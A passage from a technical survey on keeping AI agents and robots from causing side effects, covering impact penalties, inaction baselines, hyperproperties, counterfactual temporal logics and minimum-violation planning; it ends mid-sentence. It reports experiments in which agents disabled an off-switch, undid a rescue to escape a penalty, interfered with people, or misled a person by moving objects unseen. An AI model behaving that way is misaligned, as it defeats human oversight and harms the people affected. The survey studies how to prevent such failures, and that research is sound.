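The extra reward can also give the agent a reason never to finish, since it is penalized for the damage only when it finishes. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy still finishes if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting, and finishing is possible.

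### Changing what people believe

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the approach to changes in what other agents know or believe, since a person may be able to reach a cup but not find it. A robot can create false beliefs by moving things when no one is looking, or ignorance by moving them to places others don't know about. It can also do harm by causing true beliefs, for instance by giving away a surprise party.

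Breaking a person's plan matters even when she can still achieve her goal. If a robot moves the plates to another cupboard, some sequence of her actions still reaches them, so there is no goal side effect. But she will act on her beliefs and look in the old cupboard first. The 2023 method therefore uses a value $V(h, s)$ that depends on what the person has observed, $h$, which determines how she acts, and on the actual state, $s$, which determines the result of her actions.

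In kitchen experiments, a robot with no extra reward put everything in the nearest cupboard, and the person lost 7 points while she searched. If she checked only one cupboard, she never finished. In another test, the robot's shortest path knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign, and the person slipped. A robot that considered her interests but assumed she could see everything still knocked over the sign, because it expected her to notice the wet floor anyway. The new method avoided all the harm in five tests, but the researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand.

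The method penalises a false belief only if it lowers the person's reward. It does not penalise a robot for misleading someone harmlessly, although many people would object to that too.

### Looking one turn ahead

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is short-sighted because it considers only the goal that somebody pursues right after the robot stops. Suppose the robot leaves enough milk for one bowl of cereal and two people each want one. Both goals pass the test because `reset` refills the carton between them, but in reality only one person can have cereal.

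Like a goal state, the test ignores what happens during the plan, such as the robot temporarily blocking a fire exit. Klassen and McIlraith's preliminary report gives the example of someone who leaves the front door open while she goes shopping, and proposes adding up the distance from the starting state at every step. In the delivery example, if the distance is the number of changed facts other than *delivered*, the long route gets a total of 0, the short route 2 and the middle route 3. If the long route is closed, breaking the vase therefore ranks better than shutting the door, because the short route ends sooner.

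The designer also has to supply the goals. Forgetting that anyone might want to use the vase causes the same problem as forgetting to list the vase, although a few common goals may cover many facts. Klassen and colleagues mention that $H$ could include every possible goal, but with equal weights, losing a pointless goal would count as much as losing an important one. They suggest learning likely goals from data.

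### Protecting some agents at the expense of others

Klassen and colleagues warn in their ethical statement that a robot protecting the goals in its set might disrupt the environment further and block goals outside that set. An experiment in *Be Considerate* shows how protecting one agent can harm another. Three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points each time someone walks through it. With a caring coefficient of 1 for the owner, the acting agent goes around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, each intrusion counts as a loss of 200, so the agent spends 50 points on a fence. The fence forces the third agent to take the longer path too, even though the acting agent cares about that agent as much as itself.

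Some abilities are not worth preserving. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a deer that wants to eat the vegetables, and suggest giving its plans a negative weight. The designer then decides whose abilities count, and a malicious designer could use negative weights to restrict people. Comparing agents is also difficult because their rewards may be on very different scales. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving more weight to whoever is worse off, or combining the values within a group by a vote. Giving the worse-off more weight would favour the truck's plan that leaves each animal one goal, but the designer would still have to decide which agents to include.

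In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in grid worlds to increase one user's empowerment, which is roughly how much the user's actions influence what happens next. They compared a bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with the bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Their definition counts any loss, however small, so these rates do not show how much bystanders lost. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, which suggests the choice of objective matters too.

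Their measure can detect a gradual loss of influence that a test of reachable goals would miss. But *Be Considerate* points out that empowerment may also count control over things nobody wants to control.

Including bystanders in an agent's objective reduces harm to them but also makes the agent less helpful to its user. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one team which may harm an absent one. Among favours that contained a trap, a penalty for such harm reduced its frequency from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the teams that asked fell by the same 7 percentage points. With automatic reports of the errors their earlier changes had caused, agents seemed to keep helping but choose safer ways to do it.

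## Comparing a run with what would have happened otherwise

Both `dont-disturb` and the reversibility formula blame the robot for the eaten apple, because neither takes into account that the person would have eaten it anyway. From 2018 onwards, researchers who train agents with rewards added this comparison by subtracting a penalty that depends on how far the world has moved from a baseline. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at each step

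$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A large task reward can outweigh the penalty, so a cooking robot may still break eggs for an omelette.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. With this baseline, irreversible changes count against the agent no matter who causes them, which gives it a reason to interfere. This is why the learning agent took the customer's sushi off the belt.

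The inaction baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the apple in that case too, so the robot gains nothing by snatching it. But this baseline can lead to what Krakovna's group calls offsetting. In their test, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. After the rescue, the vase is intact in the actual state but broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalised at every later step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A delivery robot could have a similar reason to carry the parcel back after collecting its reward.

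To prevent this, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is then penalised for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue afterwards.

A comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Both groups therefore run two simulations in which the agent does nothing from then on, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and compare the two futures.

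Even this misses some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a robot has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalises the robot for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door later. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the robot never opened the door and the vase is intact, so the robot has a reason to shut the door.

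Shutting the door is also a kind of offsetting, but people want it. The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, together with a task reward that applies in every state where the task is complete. An agent rewarded for as long as the vase is off the belt has no reason to put it back.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna's group points out that with the stepwise baseline, a robot driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have led to a crash. A better default would be to follow the road, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

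### Three measures of the difference

One could measure deviation by how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But after any irreversible change the baseline state is out of reach, so the agent pays the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead considers every state $s$ in the set $S$ of possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

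In a deterministic environment, the reachability $R(x;y)$ is $\gamma_r^{\,n}$, where $n$ is the smallest number of steps from $x$ to $y$ and $\gamma_r$ is a discount of at most 1. If $y$ can't be reached from $x$, $R(x;y)$ is 0. The measure is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

For the delivery example, ignore the parcel and the robot's position, so that *vase*, *door* and *apple* give eight states, and set $\gamma_r=1$. Suppose that the robot could save the apple by taking it and could hand it over later. After step 1, the inaction baseline has an intact vase, an open door and no apple. Four states are reachable from there, because someone could still break the vase or shut the door. On the short route, the vase is broken and only two of those four remain, so the penalty is $(4-2)/8=1/4$. The other values follow in the same way:

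| Baseline | Short | Middle | Long | Long, robot takes the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Inaction | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the starting state as the baseline, the robot can avoid the penalty only by taking the apple. With the inaction baseline, the middle and long routes have no penalty. A discount adds a small penalty to the middle route, because reopening the door takes time. With $\gamma_r=0.9$ and one step for each change, the penalty is about 0.024 for the middle route and 0.24 for the short one.

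Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in Turner's 2019 paper, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the most reward of kind $R_i$ that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

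The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalised for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and his co-authors included gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to earn almost any reward, so a penalty for losses alone would never discourage it from avoiding shutdown. But penalising gains can also discourage useful changes, as Krakovna's group notes. If relative reachability used absolute differences, the robot that takes the apple would receive a penalty of 1/2 under the inaction baseline, because it makes four extra states reachable.

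The 2020 paper derives a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. It draws a future task $i$ with probability $F(i)$, where each task is to reach some goal state. In a deterministic environment, the agent receives an extra reward proportional to

$$\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of steps to goal $i$ from the actual state and $n'_i$ the number from the inaction baseline. Taking the larger number means the agent earns nothing for a goal that would have been out of reach anyway. The paper proves that, without a task, no policy earns more of this reward than doing nothing, so it gives the agent no reason to interfere. For the eight states above, without discounting, the short route scores 2/8 and the other routes 4/8, which is again a difference of 1/4.

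### What the early experiments found

The experiments on these penalties date from 2018 to 2020 and used small learning agents in grid worlds. Krakovna's group tested combinations of baselines and measures on the sushi belt, the vase on the belt, and a box the agent could push into a corner. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three tests. The simpler measure, difficulty of returning to the baseline state, failed on the box with every baseline.

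In Turner's 2019 tests, only the full version of AUP achieved the best outcome in all five grid worlds. With a starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a moving pallet it should have left alone. With an inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt, and with a penalty for losses only, it disabled its off-switch. The researchers built each world to expose one such fault, so these results call for the same caution as the sushi test.

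In the 2020 tests, an agent with the future-task reward and a baseline caused no interference or side effects in any world where the exact calculation was feasible. In the largest world, the exact calculation ran out of memory, so a neural network approximated the reward. The agent then caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the reward.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an ordinary learning agent in *SafeLife*, which has billions of states. In a task where new cells appear at random, AUP earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. But in another task, AUP avoided only about a quarter of the ordinary agent's side effects.

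The weight of the penalty mattered a great deal. In Turner's 2019 tests, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached its goal, because finishing cost more than it earned, and low values allowed side effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but the $Q$-values can be any numerical scores for actions, and the comparison is with a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. After each step the weight changes by

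$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ measures the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designer accepts, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha=0.05$, one full harm raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless steps lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm converges to at most $\alpha$, provided that a high enough weight eliminates harmful actions. This guarantee suits harms that are frequent and small. The weight rises only after a harm, so it can protect the next vase but not the first, and somebody has to notice each harm and give it a value.

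### Two offices with the same trace

All the penalties above use information from outside the run they apply to. A second version of the delivery example shows why a rule on single traces cannot replace them.

The second office has the same vase, door and routes, but the person is dozing. If the robot sets out at step 1, its motor wakes her and she eats the apple. If the robot waits one step first, she gets up and leaves without eating it, and the robot can then deliver the parcel. So if the robot sets out at once, the loss of the apple is a side effect, because the robot causes it and could have delivered the parcel without that loss.

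A robot that immediately takes the long route produces the same trace in both offices, with the apple gone from time 1 onward, but the right verdict differs between the two.

1. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, so it either contains this trace or does not.
2. If it contains the trace, it accepts the robot's run in the second office, where the robot causes the loss.
3. If it does not contain the trace, it rejects the run in the first office, where the robot is blameless.

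So no trace property gives the right verdict in both offices. This limit applies to LTL and to stronger languages such as QPTL, which adds quantifiers over propositions and can express every regular trace property. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) notes that neither logic can compare several executions. Recording the robot's actions in the trace does not help, because the robot takes the same steps in both offices.

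In a single known environment, a formula may still pick out the right traces. The formula $G\,\mathit{vase}\land G\,\mathit{door}\land F\,\mathit{delivered}$ works for the first office, and the designer can add $G\,\mathit{apple}$ for the second. But to know whether to add it, she must first work out whether the robot causes the loss, so the formula only records her conclusion. Even this fails if chance decides at the start which kind of office the robot is in and the vocabulary doesn't record the result, because the same trace is then right in some runs and wrong in others within one environment.

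### Noninterference and hyperproperties

Computer security researchers had encountered the same limit decades earlier. Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference, a confidentiality rule for systems that people with different clearances share. Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2009) that, under this rule, removing all commands from high-clearance users must not change anything that low-clearance users observe. Otherwise, low-clearance users could learn secrets from the difference.

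The robot corresponds to the high-clearance users, and the protected facts correspond to what the others observe. The rule then requires that removing the robot's actions would leave the protected facts unchanged, which is the inaction comparison. But the robot is supposed to change something, so the designer would exempt *delivered*. Security researchers do the same for a password checker, exempting only the information it has to reveal, which is whether a password is correct.

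Whether a trace is acceptable under noninterference depends on whether the system also has a matching trace without the secret commands, so noninterference is not a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider credit McLean with the first formal treatment of security policies as properties of sets of traces. They generalised the idea and called a set of trace sets a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty specifies which whole systems are acceptable, rather than which individual runs. They also extended Alpern and Schneider's theorem to show that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety part and a liveness part, both defined for sets of traces.

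Unlike a trace property, a hyperproperty can become false when a system loses some of its behaviour. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. But if the program always chooses the third option, its output reveals the secret. The closed loop is therefore the wrong system to check for side effects, because it usually lacks the run in which the robot does nothing. In the two offices, the closed loop for the long route contains exactly one trace, which is the same in both.

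### Quantifying over several runs

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) proposed HyperLTL, which extends LTL with names for traces. A formula begins with quantifiers such as $\forall\pi$ ("for every trace $\pi$") and $\exists\pi'$ ("for some trace $\pi'$"), and $p_\pi$ means that $p$ holds on $\pi$ at the current moment.

To write the inaction comparison, add two propositions to the environment: *idle*, meaning that the robot has done nothing so far, and *plan*, meaning that it has followed its policy so far. Let $P$ contain *vase*, *door* and *apple*. The requirement is then

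$$\forall\pi\,\exists\pi'.\;\; G\,\mathit{plan}_\pi\to\Big(G\,\mathit{idle}_{\pi'}\land G\bigwedge_{p\in P}(p_\pi\leftrightarrow p_{\pi'})\Big).$$

The formula is true when every run of the robot's policy has a matching run in which the robot does nothing and the protected facts are the same at every moment. For the long route, it is true in the first office and false in the second. It becomes true in the second office if the robot waits one step before setting out. The formula has the same structure as Clarkson and colleagues' formula for noninference, a variant of noninterference in which a dummy value replaces every secret input.

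A branching-time formula can make part of the comparison by using the *idle* proposition. $EG(\mathit{idle}\land\mathit{apple})\to A_\pi G\,\mathit{apple}$ requires the robot to preserve the apple if the apple could survive the robot's inaction. But suppose the person would have eaten the apple at step 5 and the robot crushes it at step 1. The condition on the left is false, so the formula holds without any comparison of the two runs at steps 1 to 4. Clarkson and colleagues explain that a second path quantifier in CTL\* replaces the first, so the formula after it describes only one path.

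The strict version also rejects the middle route, because the door is shut on that route and open when the robot does nothing. To allow reversible changes, the designer can use HyperCTL\*, in which path quantifiers may also appear after temporal operators:

$$\forall\pi'.\;G\,\mathit{idle}_{\pi'}\to\forall\pi.\Big(G\,\mathit{plan}_\pi\to G\big(p_{\pi'}\to\exists\rho.\,F\,p_\rho\big)\Big).$$

This means that whenever $p$ holds on the inaction run, somebody could still bring $p$ about from the current state of the robot's run. The formula has to quantify over the inaction run $\pi'$ before the robot's run $\pi$, because a new path always branches off from the path introduced most recently.

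This is weaker than relative reachability. If the robot breaks a lamp that is off, the lamp is also off on the inaction run, so the formula requires nothing, even though nobody can switch the lamp on any more. The full comparison has to consider the paths that branch off from both runs. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2014) defines a variant of HyperCTL\* whose quantifiers can also pick a path through a different state at the same time step. With it, the designer can ask whether $p$ is still possible on some path where the robot has been idle so far.

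### Running a copy of the environment

The designer can make the comparison without a new logic by changing the model. Let each state consist of two parts, $s$ and $s^0$, which start out identical. At each step, the robot's action changes $s$, while $s^0$ changes as it would if the robot did nothing. The copy in Klassen and colleagues' planner preserves the state in which the robot finished, whereas this one runs alongside the robot from the start. Write $p$ for a fact in the first part and $p^0$ for the same fact in the copy. The strict comparison is now an ordinary LTL formula, $G(p\leftrightarrow p^0)$ for each protected $p$, and the one that allows reversible changes is

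$$A_\pi G\,(EF\,p^0\to EF\,p).$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's policy in the first part and inaction in the copy, while $E$ lets the robot act freely in both. Anything that would still be possible if the robot had done nothing must also be possible after it has acted.

| Formula | Short | Middle | Long | Long, second office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G(\mathit{vase}\leftrightarrow\mathit{vase}^0)$ | false | true | true | true |
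| $G(\mathit{door}\leftrightarrow\mathit{door}^0)$ | true | false | true | true |
| $G(\mathit{apple}\leftrightarrow\mathit{apple}^0)$ | true | true | true | false |
| $A_\pi G(EF\,p^0\to EF\,p)$ for every $p$ in $P$ | false | true | true | false |

The designer can now protect every fact in the vocabulary except *delivered*, and no longer has to exempt the apple. But the comparison only tests whether the robot caused a change, not whether the task required it. The cook's broken eggs differ from the whole eggs in the copy, so the cook still violates the rule.

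Security researchers call this method self-composition. In a talk on *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider describes how it turns certain hyperproperties of a system into ordinary properties of a derived system, which existing tools can check. Clarkson and colleagues write that it does not seem able to handle requirements that combine "for every run" with "there is a run" over infinite executions. The inaction comparison avoids this problem if the environment is deterministic, because there is then only one inaction run.

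Adding the copy turns a model's $n$ states into up to $n^2$ pairs, so a million states can become a trillion. The growth is smaller in a deterministic environment, because the copy only passes through the states of one inaction run.

Chance causes a more serious problem. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. If the model draws the outcome separately for each part, the vase breaks in exactly one of them with probability $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$, so even a robot that never moves would violate $G(\mathit{vase}\leftrightarrow\mathit{vase}^0)$ in 18% of runs.

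The HyperLTL formula has the opposite fault. Because it requires only that *some* inaction run match, a robot that breaks the vase itself can pass by comparison with a run in which the person breaks it at the same moment. The comparison should instead use the run in which chance events turn out the same way. If a set $C$ of propositions records these events, the requirement becomes

$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'.\;\big(G\,\mathit{plan}_\pi\land G\,\mathit{idle}_{\pi'}\land G(\pi=_C\pi')\big)\to G(\pi=_P\pi')$$

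where $\pi=_C\pi'$ means that the two traces currently agree on every proposition in $C$. This resembles another security rule, observational determinism, under which the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs. It is also cheaper to check. With only one kind of quantifier in front, Clarkson and colleagues' algorithm needs memory that grows with the logarithm of the system's size, whereas mixing the two kinds makes the problem much harder. Their 2014 prototype handled systems of up to ten states in about ten seconds.

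Matching requires a model that separates chance from the effects of the robot's actions. In a simulator, the designer can start both runs from the same random seed, the number that determines all later "random" events. Krakovna's group writes that it is unclear how to do this outside simulations. Some events also have no counterpart in the inaction run, such as a person's replies in a conversation the robot starts. If $C$ includes those replies, no inaction run agrees with the robot's run, so the formula is true whatever damage the robot does.

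### Counterfactual temporal logics

"If the robot had done nothing, the apple would have survived" is a counterfactual statement. In the philosopher David Lewis's theory, such a statement is true if its second half holds in the possible worlds that are most similar to the actual one and make the first half true. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, use traces as the worlds and temporal formulas as the two halves. In their notation the statement about the apple is

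$$(G\,\mathit{idle})\mathrel{\square\!\!\rightarrow}(G\,\mathit{apple}).$$

For the long route, the formula is false in the first office and true in the second. The formula describes one trace, but its truth also depends on which other traces the environment allows, so it is not a trace property.

The theory also offers a way to match chance events. Finkbeiner and Siber measure similarity by a chosen set of propositions. Trace A is at least as close to the actual trace as trace B if B differs from the actual trace at every point where A does. If the chosen propositions record chance events, the closest inaction runs change as few of those events as possible. This gives an answer even when no inaction run matches exactly, but it depends on which propositions the designer chose.

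Some traces cannot be compared for closeness to the actual one. If one trace changes only what happened at step 0 and another changes only what happened at step 1, neither is closer. Lewis assumed that any two worlds are comparable, so Finkbeiner and Siber add new versions of "would" and "might" for cases with several separate sets of closest traces.

Second, there may be no closest trace. Suppose a fire exit is clear throughout the actual run, and the designer considers what would have happened if it had been blocked infinitely often. Given any trace with infinitely many blocked moments, clearing the exit at one of those moments produces a closer trace that still has infinitely many. Lewis's definition handles this case by requiring that, among traces that are close enough to the actual run, every one that makes the first half of the conditional true also makes the second half true.

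Coenen and colleagues earlier defined causes in reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. Finkbeiner and Siber say that this and similar work allowed only measures of similarity for which closest traces always exist, and so identified causes less precisely. Their own logic does not need this restriction, and they prove that an algorithm can still decide whether a formula holds of a given trace.

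### Whether a measure can do without human values

All of these comparisons require choosing which facts, states or rewards to include. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, but its penalty still depends on which states the model distinguishes. Suppose a model contains only a vase, with one intact state and one broken state. Breaking the vase makes one of the two states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. If the model instead distinguishes nine flower arrangements in the intact vase, breaking it makes nine of the ten states unreachable and the penalty rises to 9/10, even though nobody values the vase any more than before.

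Krakovna's group has itself questioned equal weights. In the 2018 paper, they write that people often care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. In the 2020 paper, they suggest learning the probabilities of future tasks in the same way. Either change would make the measure depend on human values.

Turner and his co-authors reply in their 2019 paper that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so an agent that preserves its ability to earn arbitrary rewards will often preserve what people care about, even without information about what that is. In their grid worlds, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effects, and in *SafeLife* a single one reduced them. This is good evidence that random rewards can be used to detect large disruptions, such as a wedged box or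 a destroyed pattern of cells. It is weaker evidence about subtler harms, because the researchers chose what to count as a side effect and mostly chose changes that close off many options. A subtler harm, such as replacing a family photograph with an identical print, may leave all the robot's options open.

An agent could also infer what people value from its environment. Turner's group describes work by Shah and colleagues in which an agent sees intact vases and infers that people have taken care not to break them. The designer doesn't have to supply a list, but Krakovna's group expects the method to cause interference because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

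Krakovna and her co-authors doubt that an agent would learn a general rule against side effects from human oversight alone, since this depends on how varied the supervised situations are. They expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable, and propose starting with one and correcting it with human feedback, so that people have to give less feedback. Overman and Bayati leave more of the choice to the designer. She can choose which concerns the scores in their penalty represent, and she decides which outcomes count as harm when the weight is adjusted.

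## More and less serious side effects

Relative reachability penalises a broken vase more than a shut door, whereas a temporal formula is only true or false. The formula $G\,\mathit{vase}\land G\,\mathit{door}\land F\,\mathit{delivered}$ accepts the long route and rejects the other two, so if the long route is closed, it gives the robot no reason to prefer shutting the door to breaking the vase. Without $G\,\mathit{door}$, the formula treats the long and middle routes as equally good.

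### What an objective can rank

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. They consider only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state without any memory, because common learning algorithms produce policies of this kind. In an environment $E$, an objective ranks all these policies from best to worst, with ties allowed. Let $Ord_X(E)$ be the set of rankings that formalism $X$ can produce there. Then $X$ is at least as expressive as $Y$ if

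$$Ord_X(E)\supseteq Ord_Y(E)\quad\text{for every environment } E.$$

With an LTL objective $\varphi$, the value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies $\varphi$. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment has only one run, so its value is 1 or 0. It follows that LTL cannot strictly order three such policies:

1. If the long route ranks above the middle one, $\varphi$ is true on the long route and false on the middle one.
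2. If the middle route ranks above the short one, $\varphi$ is true on the middle route, which contradicts step 1.

An ordinary reward function can distinguish more serious side effects from less serious ones. A reward of −1 for shutting the door and −10 for breaking the vase gives the three routes total rewards of 0, −1 and −10.

When outcomes depend on chance, an LTL formula can sort policies into more than two ranks, because one policy may satisfy it with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. But this ranking reflects how likely a violation is, not how serious it is, so a policy that is certain to shut the door and one that is certain to break the vase both score 0.

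The complete ranking can matter because the robot may not always find the best policy. Subramani and colleagues argue that training an agent to find it is sometimes infeasible in practice, and that an objective with the right ranking is then more likely to give a useful training signal. A designer could write several formulas and tell the planner to try them in order. This would rank the three routes, but the order is extra information that LTL doesn't contain.

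### Reward machines and absolute prohibitions

A reward machine is an automaton that changes state as it reads the run. The reward for each step depends on what happens in the environment and on the machine's state, which serves as a limited memory of the run. The objective is the discounted total reward.

Memory of earlier actions matters when harm comes from a combination of actions. One of the proofs by Subramani and colleagues carries over to a robot that goes back and forth between two halves of a bathroom and uses either bleach or ammonia in each. Using the same product in both halves is harmless, but mixing them releases toxic gas. To rank the two harmless policies above the two harmful ones, a reward would have to favour bleach in the second half if the robot used bleach in the first, and ammonia if it used ammonia. An ordinary reward cannot do this because it gives each action in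 each state a fixed value. A reward machine can keep track of which product the robot used last, and LTL can also express this task.

Unlike LTL, reward machines can also rank the three delivery routes, but they cannot express one kind of absolute prohibition that LTL can. Suppose a robot works beside a vase forever and at each step breaks it with probability $\alpha$. The formula $G\,\mathit{vase}$ has probability 1 if $\alpha=0$. If $\alpha>0$, the vase eventually breaks with probability 1, so the formula has probability 0. LTL therefore ranks the policy with $\alpha=0$ above all the others, which it treats as equally bad.

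A discounted reward can't produce this ranking. If the robot earns 1 for each step that begins with the vase intact, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-\alpha)^t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, this is 10 for $\alpha=0$ and 9.91 for $\alpha=0.001$. Other rewards behave the same way. Discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing, so a tiny change in the policy changes the total only slightly. So if all the careless policies tie with one another, the careful policy must tie with them too.

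To express the prohibition, a specification needs a value that can jump when the policy changes slightly. The value doesn't have to be limited to true or false, as it is in LTL. Subramani and colleagues show that limit-average rewards, which use the long-run average reward per step, can also express the prohibition, and these can take more than two values. However, limit-average rewards ignore anything that happens for only a finite time. If the robot shuts the door, reopens it and ends in the same state as on the long route, the two runs get the same value.

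The prohibition is also absolute only because the robot works beside the vase forever. If it passes the vase just once, $G\,\mathit{vase}$ has probability $1-\alpha$, so a one-in-a-thousand risk lowers the value only from 1 to 0.999.

### Weights for broken rules

PDDL3 lets the designer turn a path rule into a preference, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Gerevini and Long designed these soft constraints for problems with many solutions, or with goals that no single plan can achieve together. Each preference has a name, and the term `is-violated` counts its violations. A metric multiplies these counts by weights. In an example on Planning.wiki, violating one preference carries a penalty of 10, and violating another carries a penalty of 5.

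For the delivery robot, the designer could ask the planner to minimise

$$\text{steps}+10\cdot[\text{vase rule violated}]+3\cdot[\text{door rule violated}].$$

The long route totals 5, the middle route $3+3=6$ and the short route $2+10=12$, which is the intended order. If the weight for the door is 1, the middle route's total falls to 4 and it comes first. The middle route saves two steps, so by choosing the weight, the designer decides whether a shut door is worse than two extra steps.

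The penalty also depends on how the designer writes the preference. Planning.wiki notes that a plan may violate a preference once or several times, depending on how the preference is defined. If each vase has its own preference, breaking a hundred vases incurs a penalty of 1,000. With a single preference that all vases stay intact, the penalty is 10 however many break, so after the first breakage the preference no longer protects the others.

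In *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, Percassi and Gerevini (2019) translate such preferences into a form that planners can handle without supporting them directly.

### Plans that violate the rules as little as possible

Weighted preferences only reflect whether a rule was broken, but for a driving rule such as "stay in the right lane", it also matters how long the car breaks it. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) studied robots that have to reach a goal while obeying a set of safety rules. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) extended this work to continuous motion, for cases where a car must break some of the rules to reach its destination, for example because something blocks the right lane.

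Their measure, the "level of unsafety", is the cost of erasing labels from the trace until what remains satisfies the rule. For a trace $w$ and a rule $A$ with priority $\varpi(A)$, it is

$$\lambda(w,A)=\min_{I}\;\sum_{i\in I}\varpi(A),$$

where $I$ ranges over the sets of positions whose removal leaves a trace that satisfies $A$. A version for continuous time multiplies the priority by the duration of each erased state.

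Suppose each delivery trace ends when the parcel arrives. On the short route, *vase* is missing at times 1 and 2, so satisfying $G\,\mathit{vase}$ takes two erasures. On the middle route, *door* is missing at times 1, 2 and 3, so satisfying $G\,\mathit{door}$ takes three. If both rules have priority 1, the short route scores 2 and the middle route 3, so breaking the vase ranks as the less serious side effect. Raising the vase rule's priority to 10 changes the scores to 20 and 3, which reverses the ranking.

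Reyes Castro and colleagues also let the designer sort rules into classes. The planner compares the total for the most important class first, and looks at the next class only if there is a tie. If the vase rule is in the top class and the door rule in the one below, the scores are:

| Route | Vase class | Door class |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 3 |
| Short | 2 | 0 |

This ranks the long route first, the middle route second and the short route last, however long the door stays shut. The designer only has to supply the order of the two classes, which is easier than deciding how many shut doors are as bad as one broken vase. The numerical priorities still matter within a class.

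The measure works better for temporary harm, such as a car leaving its lane and then returning, than for lasting harm, such as a vase that stays broken after the plan ends. If every route breaks the vase, the robot can lower its score by breaking it at the last step, because only one label then needs erasing, even though the result is no better for the owner.

This method's planner first requires the car to reach its destination and then minimises the violations, so it will break even a top-class rule if no other path exists. Weld and Etzioni's agent would refuse the task in that case, because `dont-disturb` overrides the goal. The planner in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) instead looks for a trace that satisfies as many high-priority tasks as possible, so the robot can give up part of its mission.

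### The margin by which a rule holds

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal operators to measured quantities, such as a distance in metres. Besides a verdict, it can give each run a number called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if the run violates it. For a quantity $x$ and a limit $c$, the main rules are

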